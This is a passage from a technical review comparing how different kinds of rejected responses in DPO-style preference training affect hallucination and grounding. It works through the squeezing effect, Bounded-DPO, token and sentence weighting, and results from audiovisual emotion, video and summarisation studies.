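A grounding dataset has the same weakness if, in many of its pairs, both responses are grounded and differ only in style. The probability that the chosen response loses could then go to an ungrounded answer. The refusal experiment used small models, but it shows that this problem can reverse the intended effect of training.

### Pushing down text that is already unlikely

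Very dissimilar responses carry a different risk, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of one token, the total probability of the others must rise. Most of the gain goes to the token that was already most probable, and the remaining tokens may become less probable.

To see why, suppose four tokens have the probabilities in the second column below, and one training step lowers the log-probability of one of them. The step lowers that token's logit and raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The last two columns show the result of a step of size 1 on the logits.

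| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

When training pushes down D, the least probable token, A gains 0.11 in probability, and about two-thirds of that comes from B and C. When training pushes down B instead, A gains more, but only about a sixth of the gain comes from the other tokens. Pushing down an improbable token therefore takes more probability from tokens that weren't rejected, for each unit it removes from the one that was.

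This example covers only the push against the rejected response. While the two answers share the same preceding words, the push towards the chosen token cancels the changes that the push against the rejected token makes to the other logits. The squeezing effect applies after the answers diverge, and an irrelevant response usually diverges at the first or second word. Because the parameters are shared across contexts, the effects can spread to answers about the patient.

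Ren and Sutherland looked for this in models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, training on 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. During DPO, the log-probability of every answer they tracked fell, including rephrasings of the chosen response. To find where the probability had gone, they took the most probable token at each position of the chosen response and added up these tokens' log-probabilities. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

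The model had become much more confident in its own first guesses. If it first guessed amoxicillin for the patient's treatment, this kind of training could reinforce the error. Eight epochs is a lot for DPO, so the effect would presumably be smaller in a typical run of one to three.

Responses sampled from the model itself are less exposed to squeezing because the model already gives them a fairly high probability. Irrelevant responses are at the other extreme. Their gradient weight shrinks quickly, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* that it does not shrink quickly enough. They describe a vulnerable range where σ(m) is roughly 0.8 to 0.99, so the gradient weight is still between 0.2 and 0.01. With β at 0.1, this is a gap of about 14 to 46 between the two log-ratios. An irrelevant response falling to −60 passes through the whole range.

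Their remedy is to multiply the rejected log-ratio by a "cooling weight":

$$w_{\text{cool}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}(y_r) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}(y_r)$ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a threshold for what counts as easy, and τ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. The cooling weight depends on the response's current probability, so it can be small from the first step, unlike the gradient weight.

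The cooling weight also turns an easy pair into what is, in practice, a supervised fine-tuning example. Suppose the rejected log-ratio is −60 and the cooling weight is 0.05. The margin is then only 0.3, and the gradient weight is 0.43 instead of the 0.0025 it would be without cooling. The push towards the chosen response stays strong, while the push against the rejected one is only a twentieth as strong.

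With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, this method scored 142.6 on a standard measure of overlap with human image captions, while DPO scored 136.9. On MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, it scored 89.6 and DPO scored 84.9. These scores are averages over five runs on a fairly large model, so they are more reliable than many results in this area. But the method also changes the fine-tuning stage before DPO, and neither test directly measures how often the model makes unsupported claims.

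Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses were no longer improbable when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, this model's answers beat those from the usual procedure in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude. For grounding, this would mean first teaching the model to write hallucinated answers and then relying on DPO to remove them, which seems risky without a test of how many remain.

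### Limiting the pull of the rejected response

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes displacement to the loss itself. Training can make the DPO loss arbitrarily small by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, even if the chosen response also becomes less likely. The paper examines two existing remedies before proposing its own.

One option is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a constant α, but the DPO part of the gradient shrinks as the margin grows and the added part does not. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the added term pulls on the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. In a small test, the model moved far from the reference model as a result.

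The other remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was at the start:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r) - \lambda \max(0, -\rho(y_c))]\big)$$

If the log-ratios are −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one, the ordinary DPO margin is 1.0. With λ = 2, the penalty cancels this margin and the loss returns to 0.69. Once the chosen response is back at its original probability, the penalty disappears and the method is the same as DPO. Cho, Oh and colleagues found in a toy example that the method could still move probability to answers outside the pair.

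Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

Even if the trained model's probability for the rejected response falls to zero, the mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability. The log-ratio ρ(y_r) becomes log(λe^{ρ(y_r)} + 1 − λ), which never goes below −0.69 when λ is 0.5, the paper's recommended value. The rejected response can therefore add at most 0.069 to the margin when β is 0.1, and any further reduction in the loss must come from the chosen response. For a single pair, the paper proves that the chosen response keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss never rises during training.

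This greatly reduces the difference between the two kinds of rejected response. At a log-ratio of −5, the push against the rejected response is less than 1 per cent of the push towards the chosen one. A 100-token football report reaches that point when its tokens have lost about 5 per cent of their probability on average. A one-word hallucination reaches it when the wrong answer is 150 times less probable than before, which is probably enough.

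The table compares the methods on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test and model | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO with fine-tuning term | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.25 | 26.46 | 25.95 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73 | 72.46 | 73.53 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.45 | 29.04 | 26.91 | 29.95 |

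Bounded-DPO beat the next best method by 0.6 to 0.9 points each time. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so gaps of this size could be due to chance. They did not test grounding.

### Weighting the words that matter

Another group of methods changes how much each part of a response counts. They replace the log-ratio with a weighted sum over tokens:

$$\rho_w(y) = \sum_t w_t\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

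If every weight is 1, this is ordinary DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sets the weights by line. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets them by sentence, and Dutulescu and colleagues set them by token.

| Method | Weights in the chosen response | Weights in the rejected response |
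|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 1 for rewritten lines, γ for the rest | 1 for lines citing an earlier scan, γ for the rest |
| Gu and colleagues | 1 for correct sentences, 0 for incorrect ones | 1 for incorrect sentences, 0 for correct ones |
| Dutulescu and colleagues | 1 for every token | Between 0.27 and 0.73, depending on the token |

When the rejected response is a near-copy of the chosen one, the DPO gradient terms for their shared opening cancel. After the responses diverge, the terms for a sentence that appears in both no longer cancel exactly, because the sentence follows different text in each. Papers on these methods usually argue that DPO penalises correct words in the rejected response, which is therefore only partly true of near-copies.

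The radiology experiment is the most direct test of grounding. Models that write chest X-ray reports often refer to an earlier scan that isn't in their input, for example by saying that a condition has worsened. Banerjee and colleagues used 19,806 real reports containing such references as the rejected responses. For the chosen responses, they used the same reports after GPT-4 had removed only those references.

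| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | Reports with a major clinical error (33 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 64% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.28 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 (ordinary) | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 70% |

Ordinary DPO removed more than two-thirds of the invented references, although GPT-4 had missed about 40 per cent of such references when preparing the chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the same cleaned reports made little difference, so the rejected responses were essential. Line weights with γ = 0.5 reduced invented references further, but the reports became less accurate in other respects, and an automatic measure of clinical content fell from 0.20 to 0.17. These results are fairly strong evidence for using near-copies as rejected responses, but weak evidence for using line weights.

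Gu and colleagues tested factual accuracy without a source document. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a specialised model label every sentence as correct or hallucinated, and paired the best answer with the worst. On the test questions, the share of correct sentences was 49.2 per cent before training, 68.4 per cent after ordinary DPO and 77.5 per cent after DPO with the sentence weights, averaged over five runs.

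The same labelling model prepared the training data and scored this test, which probably inflates the gains. FactScore, a separate measure, gave 19.4, 23.4 and 25.6 per cent. On a different test, writing biographies, the weighted model's score rose from 30.3 to 39.4 per cent, partly because it made fewer claims. Correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, and incorrect facts fell by more, from 31.6 to 15.2.

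In one variation, the model saw a reference document when writing the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, and the training prompt left the document out. Accuracy fell to 39.4 per cent, below that of the untrained model. The trained model produced many more statements, most of them wrong, perhaps because it had learned to give the kind of detail found in a document without having one. The chosen response should rest only on what the model will see in the prompt.

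Sentence weights do not help with the amoxicillin answer, because it is a single sentence and all of it counts as incorrect. Token weights can be more precise. Dutulescu and colleagues calculate them before training in the following steps.

1. For each token of the rejected response, compute the parameter change that would make it more probable.
2. Compute the corresponding change for the whole chosen response, and its average over all the chosen responses in the dataset.
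3. Take the inner product of the token's change with each of these two, and keep the larger value, s_t. A high value means that penalising the token would also make good answers less probable.
4. Convert the value into a weight:

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Every rejected token, from the most useful to the most clearly wrong, therefore still receives a penalty, but a weaker one than under DPO. The chosen tokens keep a weight of 1, so the gradients from a shared opening no longer cancel. Training makes that opening somewhat more probable, which probably counteracts displacement.

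GAW-PO averaged 41.99 on 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.02 when each was used to train a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on about 209,000 pairs. That comparison is unreliable because GAW-PO's learning rate was five times as high. A second experiment used the same learning rate for both and varied β. DPO did best with β around 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO had its best average, 47.82.

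Most of this stability did not depend on choosing the right tokens. When every rejected token had the same weight, 0.489, the average at β = 0.002 was still 45.73. Random weights gave 44.46. Matching the weights to the tokens added about 2 points over uniform weights, and more than half of that gain came from a single coding benchmark. Computing the matched weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although later runs can reuse them.

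The benchmarks covered mathematics, reasoning, code and general knowledge, so the effect on grounding is unknown, but one of the paper's examples is encouraging. The task was to list the drug combinations in a sentence, and the rejected response listed a gene and a laboratory technique as drugs. The tokens that began the invented entry received high weights, while the drug names it had copied correctly received low ones.

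## A direct comparison in audiovisual models

Chaubey and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the three kinds of rejected response. They trained an audiovisual model six times with different rejected responses and gave each version the same test. Hallucinated and misattributed responses worked better than irrelevant ones, but most of the improvement over the untrained model probably came from other parts of the training. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, kept irrelevant responses for video models, but did not test them separately.

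### The model and the test

The model is meant to explain the emotion of a person in a clip a few seconds long, using both sound and picture. It has about 7 billion parameters and is a modified version of EmotionLLaMA, an open model for the same task. Before preference training, Chaubey and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions about clips from the same two collections that supplied the preference data. They then trained it on the 41,687 preference samples for one pass, with β at 0.1. For this step they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the language model's original weights unchanged.

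The test, EmoReAlM, has 4,000 multiple-choice questions about 2,649 clips from a third collection. GPT-4o described the sound and picture of each clip separately, then wrote questions from the descriptions. The team removed any question that three language models could all answer from the text alone. The team showed 5,400 of the questions and their clips to 471 people, kept the 3,959 for which a majority chose the intended answer, and corrected another 41 by hand.

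There are three groups of questions:

- Basic reasoning questions ask which of four explanations of the person's emotion is right.
- Agreement questions ask whether the sound and the picture convey the same emotion.
- Stress-test questions ask whether a particular cue suggests the person's emotion. The right answer is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half.

In one clip, a man comes out of a building, yawns and laughs, and there are bicycles parked outside. The answer to a stress-test question about whether his laughter suggests joy is "yes". The answer is "no" for the bicycles, which are in the clip but do not explain his mood, and also "no" for clapping, because he does not clap. The bicycle question corresponds to the misattributed rejected responses, and the clapping question to the hallucinated ones.

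For agreement and stress-test questions, the paper reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on the "yes" questions and accuracy on the "no" questions. A model that always answered "no" would have an F1 of zero but would score 100 per cent on both misattributed and invented cues, because the correct answer to all of those questions is "no". The base model tended to answer "yes". On stress-test questions about the picture, for example, it answered 87 per cent of the "yes" questions correctly but only 46 per cent of the "no" questions.

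### What changed with the rejected response

The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for agreement and the whole stress test, where it gives F1.

| Rejected responses | Basic reasoning | Agreement (F1) | Whole stress test (F1) | Misattributed cues | Invented cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 77.3 | 34.6 | 55.1 | 47.3 | 39.2 |
| Irrelevant only | 82.4 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 88.9 |
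| Hallucinated only | 84.0 | 58.3 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 97.9 |
| Misattributed only | 83.2 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 90.9 |
| Hallucinated and irrelevant | 83.4 | 57.6 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Misattributed and irrelevant | 83.1 | 57.3 | 84.9 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| Hallucinated and misattributed | 85.2 | 60.1 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 97.6 |

Each informative kind of rejected response worked best against its own type of error. Compared with irrelevant responses, hallucinated ones cut the error rate on invented cues from 11.1 to 2.1 per cent, and misattributed ones cut the rate on misattributed cues from 14.9 to 8.4 per cent. The paper's discussion reverses the two, crediting hallucinated responses with the improvement on misattributed cues, but its separate test of different weights agrees with the table.

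Some benefit also carried over between types. Training on hallucinated responses alone scored 3.4 points higher on misattributed cues than training on irrelevant ones. Combining the two informative kinds kept nearly all of the advantage of each and gave the best score in every column except invented cues, where it was 0.3 points behind hallucinated responses alone.

Adding an irrelevant response to either kind of informative response lowered all five scores, by between 0.1 and 1.3 points. These ten declines are only weak evidence that irrelevant responses cause harm, because they come from two training runs and the stress-test F1 partly overlaps with the two columns to its right. The irrelevant response also took 30 per cent of the weight given to rejected responses, and the lower weight on the informative response could alone explain the declines. Still, the results don't support adding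 irrelevant responses.

Chaubey and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs. The test also adds uncertainty because the misattributed and invented columns each cover only a few hundred questions, which gives a score near 90 per cent a margin of error of about three points either way. Comparisons between versions are probably somewhat more precise because every version answered the same questions. The nine-point advantage of hallucinated over irrelevant responses on invented cues is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of questions, but a one-point difference could easily be.

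The improvements do not simply reflect a habit of answering "no". The irrelevant-only version's F1 of 81.4 implies that it answered roughly 77 per cent of the "yes" questions correctly, about the same as the base model. The version with both informative kinds improved on these questions from 87 to 93 per cent for the picture and from 65 to 71 per cent for sound, though it still wrongly rejected almost three in ten genuine sound cues.

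### Why the irrelevant-only result is so high

In the irrelevant-only row, accuracy on invented cues rose from 39.2 to 88.9 per cent, but the irrelevant responses may not account for all of that gain. All six versions also trained on rejected inputs (altered clips that should make the chosen answer less likely) and had a penalty on answers that a language model could guess from the question alone.

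Chaubey and colleagues also trained the same base model with ordinary DPO, without either addition. For each pair, they randomly picked a hallucinated or misattributed response as the rejected one. The table compares this model with some of their other versions, averaging the scores for sound and picture.

| Rejected responses | Rejected inputs | Text-only penalty | Misattributed cues | Invented cues |
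|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No | No | 47.3 | 39.2 |
| Hallucinated or misattributed, at random | No | No | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Hallucinated and misattributed | Yes | No | 86.4 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant only | Yes | Yes | 85.1 | 88.9 |
| Hallucinated and misattributed | Yes | Yes | 92.7 | 97.6 |

With ordinary DPO, the more informative responses raised accuracy by only 6 and 9 points, while the irrelevant-only version raised it by 38 and 50. The irrelevant responses probably account for only a small part of that larger gain, because they did worse than the informative ones whenever the rest of the training was the same.

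Measuring their contribution would require a version with rejected inputs but no response pairs, and the paper has none. Its main ablation includes a version "without" the preference between responses, but the loss function for that version still contains one rejected response per question, and the paper does not specify which kind. This version scored 84.9 per cent on misattributed cues and 88.4 per cent on invented ones.

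These scores are almost the same as the irrelevant-only version's, so the two may be nearly identical experiments. If so, the differences between them roughly indicate how much results vary between runs. The largest difference is 2.0 points, in the stress-test F1, and every loss from adding an irrelevant response is smaller.

The irrelevant responses may also have been more informative than the term implies, because most were probably closer to hallucinated responses. For questions about the picture, the instructions were to invent a cue that would not normally explain the emotion. Using answers from unrelated clips as the rejected responses might have led to a score below 88.9 per cent on invented cues, but the experiment did not test this.

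### Training and testing on the same errors

The test favours the informative responses because it measures the same types of error that they contain. The instructions for writing invented-cue questions and hallucinated responses specify almost exactly the same kind of cue, and the misattributed questions and responses match in a similar way. The model could not have succeeded just by memorising clips or one writer's phrasing, because the training and test clips were different, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training data while GPT-4o wrote the test.

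No group of stress-test questions covers cues that are both absent and unrelated to the emotion. Irrelevant rejected responses might be most useful against errors involving such cues, and the test would not detect that benefit. This gap may matter little if models rarely make those errors.

The size of the overall gain also suggests that training on data similar to the test helped. On the leaderboard from Chaubey and colleagues, the small model with the full method averages 83.3 per cent over the five parts of EmoReAlM, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the commercial model that generated the small model's training data, averages 72.1 per cent.

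Results on other datasets partly address this concern. In the table below, the first two columns give the percentage of clips for which the model named the right emotion, and the third gives an F1 score for the same task. The last two columns give GPT-4o's scores, from 1 to 10, for longer descriptions of clips from the EMER dataset, with higher scores for fewer errors. "Both kinds" means hallucinated and misattributed responses.

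| Training | DFEW | RAVDESS | MER2023 | EMER: cues that explain the emotion | EMER: no invented cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 53.0 | 89.2 | 5.41 | 5.19 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.9 | 52.9 | 88.6 | 5.96 | 5.48 |
| Both kinds, with rejected inputs | 62.3 | 53.6 | 90.1 | 6.58 | 6.07 |
| Full method | 64.2 | 55.5 | 92.2 | 7.09 | 6.75 |

The EMER scores are the most relevant to grounding, because the model has to choose which cues to mention instead of accepting or rejecting one that a question suggests. They show that the full method also helps beyond yes/no questions. However, GPT-4o compared each answer with a written description instead of the clip, so it could treat a real cue as invented if the description omitted it. Ordinary DPO improved the EMER scores a little but did not help the model name emotions.

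Chaubey and colleagues also asked 40 people to compare descriptions from six models. Participants chose the full method's description as the best account of the person's emotion 55 per cent of the time, and as the best at connecting the emotion with cues 43 per cent of the time. Random choices would have given about 17 per cent. Participants chose it as the most inconsistent with the clip 4.7 per cent of the time, but the next best model had a similar figure of 5.6 per cent. The percentages for the last question add up to 110, so participants may have been able to choose more than one model, or the figures may contain an error.

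These results support the full method, but not any particular kind of rejected response. The other five models in the human comparison were existing systems, and none was the same base model trained with irrelevant responses. The tests on other datasets do not include the irrelevant-only version either. The evidence that informative rejected responses work better than irrelevant ones therefore comes only from EmoReAlM.

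### The evidence from VistaDPO

Huang and colleagues argue that video models hallucinate in two ways, by inferring content that is not in the video and by getting details of the real content wrong. Their method, VistaDPO, includes a rejected response for each kind of error. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Video-LLaVA and PLLaVA, for three passes through their dataset of about 7,200 pairs.

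The main test was VideoHallucer, which pairs a basic question about something in a video with a question about something that is not in it. The overall score counts only the pairs for which the model answers both questions correctly. It rose from 17.8 to 54.3 per cent for Video-LLaVA and from 38.1 to 57.8 per cent for PLLaVA. On EventHallusion, a second test of video hallucination, overall accuracy on yes/no questions rose by 21 points for Video-LLaVA and 8 points for PLLaVA.

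Both models also improved on general questions about videos. Some of those gains may be due to familiarity with the datasets, because some of the preference data came from their validation sets. But TGIF-QA was not among the sources, and Video-LLaVA's accuracy on it still rose from 48.4 to 74.1 per cent.

VistaDPO adds several losses to the one that compares responses. The next table shows how Video-LLaVA's VideoHallucer scores changed as training included more of these losses.

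| Training | Basic questions | Hallucination questions | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary DPO on the VistaDPO data | 95.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Two kinds of rejected response | 95.8 | 52.3 | 39.8 |
| The same, with unrelated videos as rejected inputs | 97.2 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| Full method | 98.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 |

Replacing ordinary DPO with the loss that uses two kinds of rejected response raised the overall score by only 1.7 points. This is the only result in the paper that isolates the response loss, and it does not separate the contributions of the two kinds. Huang and colleagues do not specify whether ordinary DPO used the "relevant" or the "irrelevant" rejected response, so the gain could have come from adding either one. They also do not report variation between runs, so the true difference could be close to zero.

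The choice of dataset mattered more. Hound-DPO, an earlier method, applied ordinary DPO to a different set of video preference pairs. Video-LLaVA scored 29.5 per cent overall after this training, 8.6 points lower than after ordinary DPO on the VistaDPO data. Hound-DPO training also lowered accuracy on the basic questions from 95.1 to 83.4 per cent, so the model was making more false denials. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality and coverage of their data. But the two datasets differ in many ways, so the result does not show that irrelevant responses caused the improvement.

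Ordinary DPO had a much larger effect here than in the emotion experiment. It more than doubled Video-LLaVA's overall score, but improved the emotion model's accuracy on misattributed and invented cues by less than ten points. Longer training may be one reason. Huang and colleagues made three passes through their data, while Chaubey and colleagues made one at the same learning rate. The base models, questions and quality of the pairs also differed. The emotion model's results alone don't show that response pairs contribute little without rejected inputs.

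### What the two papers disagree about

Chaubey and colleagues compare their method with a baseline called Vista-DPO†, which adapts VistaDPO to clips with sound. The baseline used rejected inputs and the hallucinated and misattributed responses from their paper, but no irrelevant responses or text-only penalty. It averaged 76.9 per cent on EmoReAlM, 6.4 points below the full method. That gap reflects the text-only penalty and a different way of choosing rejected inputs, so it is not evidence against using irrelevant responses, as the original VistaDPO does.

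The disagreement is also narrower than the labels suggest, because some of the "irrelevant" responses in VistaDPO are hallucinated. For example, one question asks what is on the left of a river, and the right answer is a tall tree. The "relevant" rejected response mentions a fountain and the "irrelevant" one mentions a wooden bench, but the dataset marks both as absent from the video. Chaubey and colleagues also train on responses that mention absent things, as long as they fit the emotion. The papers disagree about whether a less plausible hallucination is still useful alongside a more plausible error. The emotion experiment suggests that it is not, and VistaDPO has no result that contradicts this.

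Three of the four people behind the emotion experiment made the same choice in later work. In *MoD-DPO*, Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026) train models to answer questions about either the sound or the picture of a clip without confusing the two. They use rejected responses that borrow information from the wrong source, rather than completely irrelevant ones. For a clip of a panting dog, one question is whether a chair is making a sound. The rejected response is yes, because the dog "can be seen barking on the noisy chair".

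The full method raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 Omni, an open audiovisual model, from 72.1 to 80.4 per cent on AVHBench, which tests whether models confuse sound and picture. Accuracy rose by 14 points on questions with the answer "yes" and by about 3 on those with the answer "no", so the model gave fewer false denials and fewer false confirmations. *MoD-DPO* trained the competing DPO methods on the same preference data, so it shows that a method using hallucinated rejected responses can work but does not test whether irrelevant ones would have done worse.

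None of these papers tests answers taken from unrelated clips, which are the easiest irrelevant responses to produce. A better experiment would train several versions of the same base model, one with rejected inputs alone and the others with swapped, hallucinated or misattributed responses added, and repeat each training run several times. It would also need test questions about errors that none of the training responses contained. By March 2026, Chaubey and colleagues had released the emotion model's trained weights and evaluation scripts but not its training code, so other researchers would have had to rebuild the training procedure first.

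## How far from the input the rejected response should be

Rejected responses range from answers with one subtle error to answers unrelated to the input. Several studies vary this distance from the input while keeping the task and model the same. The best grounding results so far come from rejected responses that are recognisably about the input but clearly wrong. The evidence is uneven, though, and some of the studies measure correctness or error detection instead of grounding.

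### Setting the distance with one number

SCOPE, the method that produced the noisy descriptions of Governor Chamberlain, gives the most systematic evidence. Duong and colleagues start from the idea that models hallucinate when general patterns from their training override the input. They imitate this by having a model without access to the input write part of each rejected response. The method has four steps.

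1. Split the training data, which consist of inputs and reference answers, into two halves.
2. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the first half.
3. Write a rejected response for each input in the second half, one token at a time. With probability α, the next token comes from the original pretrained model, which sees only the text written so far. Otherwise it comes from the fine-tuned model, which also sees the input.
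4. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO on the second half, with the reference answers as the chosen responses and β at 0.1.

In step 3, each token of the rejected response therefore comes from the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})$$

This needs no annotators or second family of models. Holding back half the data for DPO only slightly lowered Llama-2-7B's faithfulness score on a validation set, from 46.0 after fine-tuning on all the examples to 45.6 after fine-tuning on half. Fine-tuning on a quarter or three-quarters of the data gave slightly worse final results than an even split.

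The table shows what α does to the description of Chamberlain, the 76th governor of South Carolina from 1874.

| α | Content of the rejected response |
|---|---|
| 0 | He was the 76th governor, in 1874 (correct) |
| 0.1 | The same, plus a claim that he was the first governor elected by popular vote |
| 0.4 | He was the first woman elected governor in the United States, in 1876 |
| 0.5 | He was the 7th governor, took office in December 1974 and also served in Congress |
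| 0.9 | A fragment that looks like the classification of a species |

### What happened at each distance

Duong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with different values of α on ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions, and found three regimes. They saw the same pattern on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

At low α, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, as often happens with near-copies. The model began to repeat itself, and its faithfulness and overlap with the reference texts fell. At high α, the two responses were easy to tell apart and the model learned very little, so its scores returned to those of ordinary fine-tuning. Around 0.5, the probability of the chosen responses held steady, and that of the rejected responses fell more gradually than at high α. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results.

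Duong and colleagues explain the failure at low α by the similarity of the two responses. Mislabelled pairs are probably another cause. At α = 0, the rejected response is the fine-tuned model's own answer, which is often grounded, as in the table. At α = 0.1, a 20-token answer has a 12 per cent chance of containing no token from the model that cannot see the input, and any tokens it does supply may be harmless words such as "of". DPO then penalises many answers that have nothing wrong with them. The result is therefore not good evidence against using subtle hallucinations as rejected responses when someone has checked that they are hallucinations.

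The useful range is also further from the truth than "plausible" might suggest. Nobody who had seen the table would believe the descriptions at 0.4 and 0.5. Both are still about the right man, and rejecting them requires some use of the input, while the species fragment can be rejected without it.

### Gains in faithfulness and loss of overlap

For the main experiments, Duong and colleagues used validation data to choose α for each dataset from the range 0.4 to 0.6. The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning on all the data with SCOPE for Llama-2-7B. Faithfulness is an entailment score in every row. For the first four datasets, where the task is to turn structured data into text, it also penalises omitted facts. For the three summarisation datasets, it is AlignScore, which estimates how well the source supports the summary. Overlap counts words and phrases shared with the reference text.

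| Dataset | Faithfulness, fine-tuning | Faithfulness, SCOPE | Overlap, fine-tuning | Overlap, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia tables) | 46.4 | 51.9 | – | – |
| E2E (restaurant data) | 92.6 | 94.6 | 41.8 | 38.7 |
| FeTaQA (questions about tables) | 39.1 | 43.0 | 39.7 | 39.0 |
| WebNLG (knowledge graphs) | 79.4 | 83.4 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| SAMSum (chats) | 80.7 | 83.7 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| XSum (BBC articles) | 56.3 | 65.1 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
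| PubMed (medical articles) | 46.9 | 58.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 |

Faithfulness rose on all seven datasets. On XSum, the best of four competing methods reached only 57.6. Results for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B were similar, except that the 13B model's score on E2E fell from 93.4 to 91.6.

The loss of overlap is largest on XSum, and part of it is probably desirable. Maynez and colleagues found that most of the journalists' own summaries in XSum contain unsupported additions. A model that stops inventing details will therefore match them less well. But SCOPE's XSum summaries also tend to quote the article directly, which raises entailment scores, so some of the 8.8-point gain may reflect copying.

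Other judges also preferred SCOPE. GPT-4 rated its XSum summary more faithful than the fine-tuned model's in 61 per cent of cases and less faithful in 36 per cent. Five people compared 125 pairs of ToTTo descriptions and preferred SCOPE in 40 per cent and fine-tuning in 15 per cent, with the rest tied. Nobody ran a human comparison on XSum, where copying is the main concern.

The strength of the DPO penalty, β, also affects the trade-off. When Duong and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on XSum, overlap recovered from 30.7 to 33.8, but AlignScore fell from 65.4 to 57.5, close to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were smaller for a general-purpose assistant trained on the Alpaca instruction dataset, where SCOPE raised the XSum score from 84.7 to 86.6.

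### Editing a good summary by degrees

A developer can also control the distance by editing the chosen response more or less heavily. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, did this for small models that summarise news. To create contradictions, they extracted the names, dates and other entities from a correct summary and had a language model replace them with similar but false ones. To create additions, they had Llama-3.1-8B paraphrase sentences and add unsupported details. Light additions affected one sentence, and heavy additions affected at least half the sentences.

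Each trained model's score is the share of statements in its summaries that the source supports, as judged by GPT-4o. This measures grounding directly. The results below are for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

| Errors in the rejected responses | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Contradictions only | 0.71 |
| Contradictions and light additions | 0.77 |
| Contradictions and heavy additions | 0.71 |
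| Contradictions with both light and heavy additions | 0.74 |

As in the SCOPE result, the best score is in the middle of the range. A summary with only its entities swapped is closest to the chosen response, and one with most sentences rewritten is furthest from it. Lakara and colleagues suggest that heavy rewriting leads the model to learn the style of the chosen summaries instead of their faithfulness.

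However, these differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. The best score, 0.77, has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the whole range in the table is about one and a half standard deviations. The baseline is also uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives both 0.72 and 0.74 for the untrained model and both 0.73 and 0.75 for the fine-tuned one. Near-copies can also work well, as they did for Banerjee and colleagues' X-ray reports. Those pairs differed in an error that such models were known to make often, and targeting a common error may matter more than how many words are changed.

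Lakara and colleagues also tested losses that use several rejected responses for each chosen one, which the next section covers.

### When the model without the input knows the task

The pretrained model in SCOPE isn't given the input and hasn't been trained on the task, so its contributions can be wrong in format as well as content, and DPO may teach the model being trained to recognise the format. Kebir, Guigue and colleagues (2026) separate the two problems in *RAC*. They train a search assistant to ask clarifying questions when a query is ambiguous. A good question should be about something the retrieved passages can answer.

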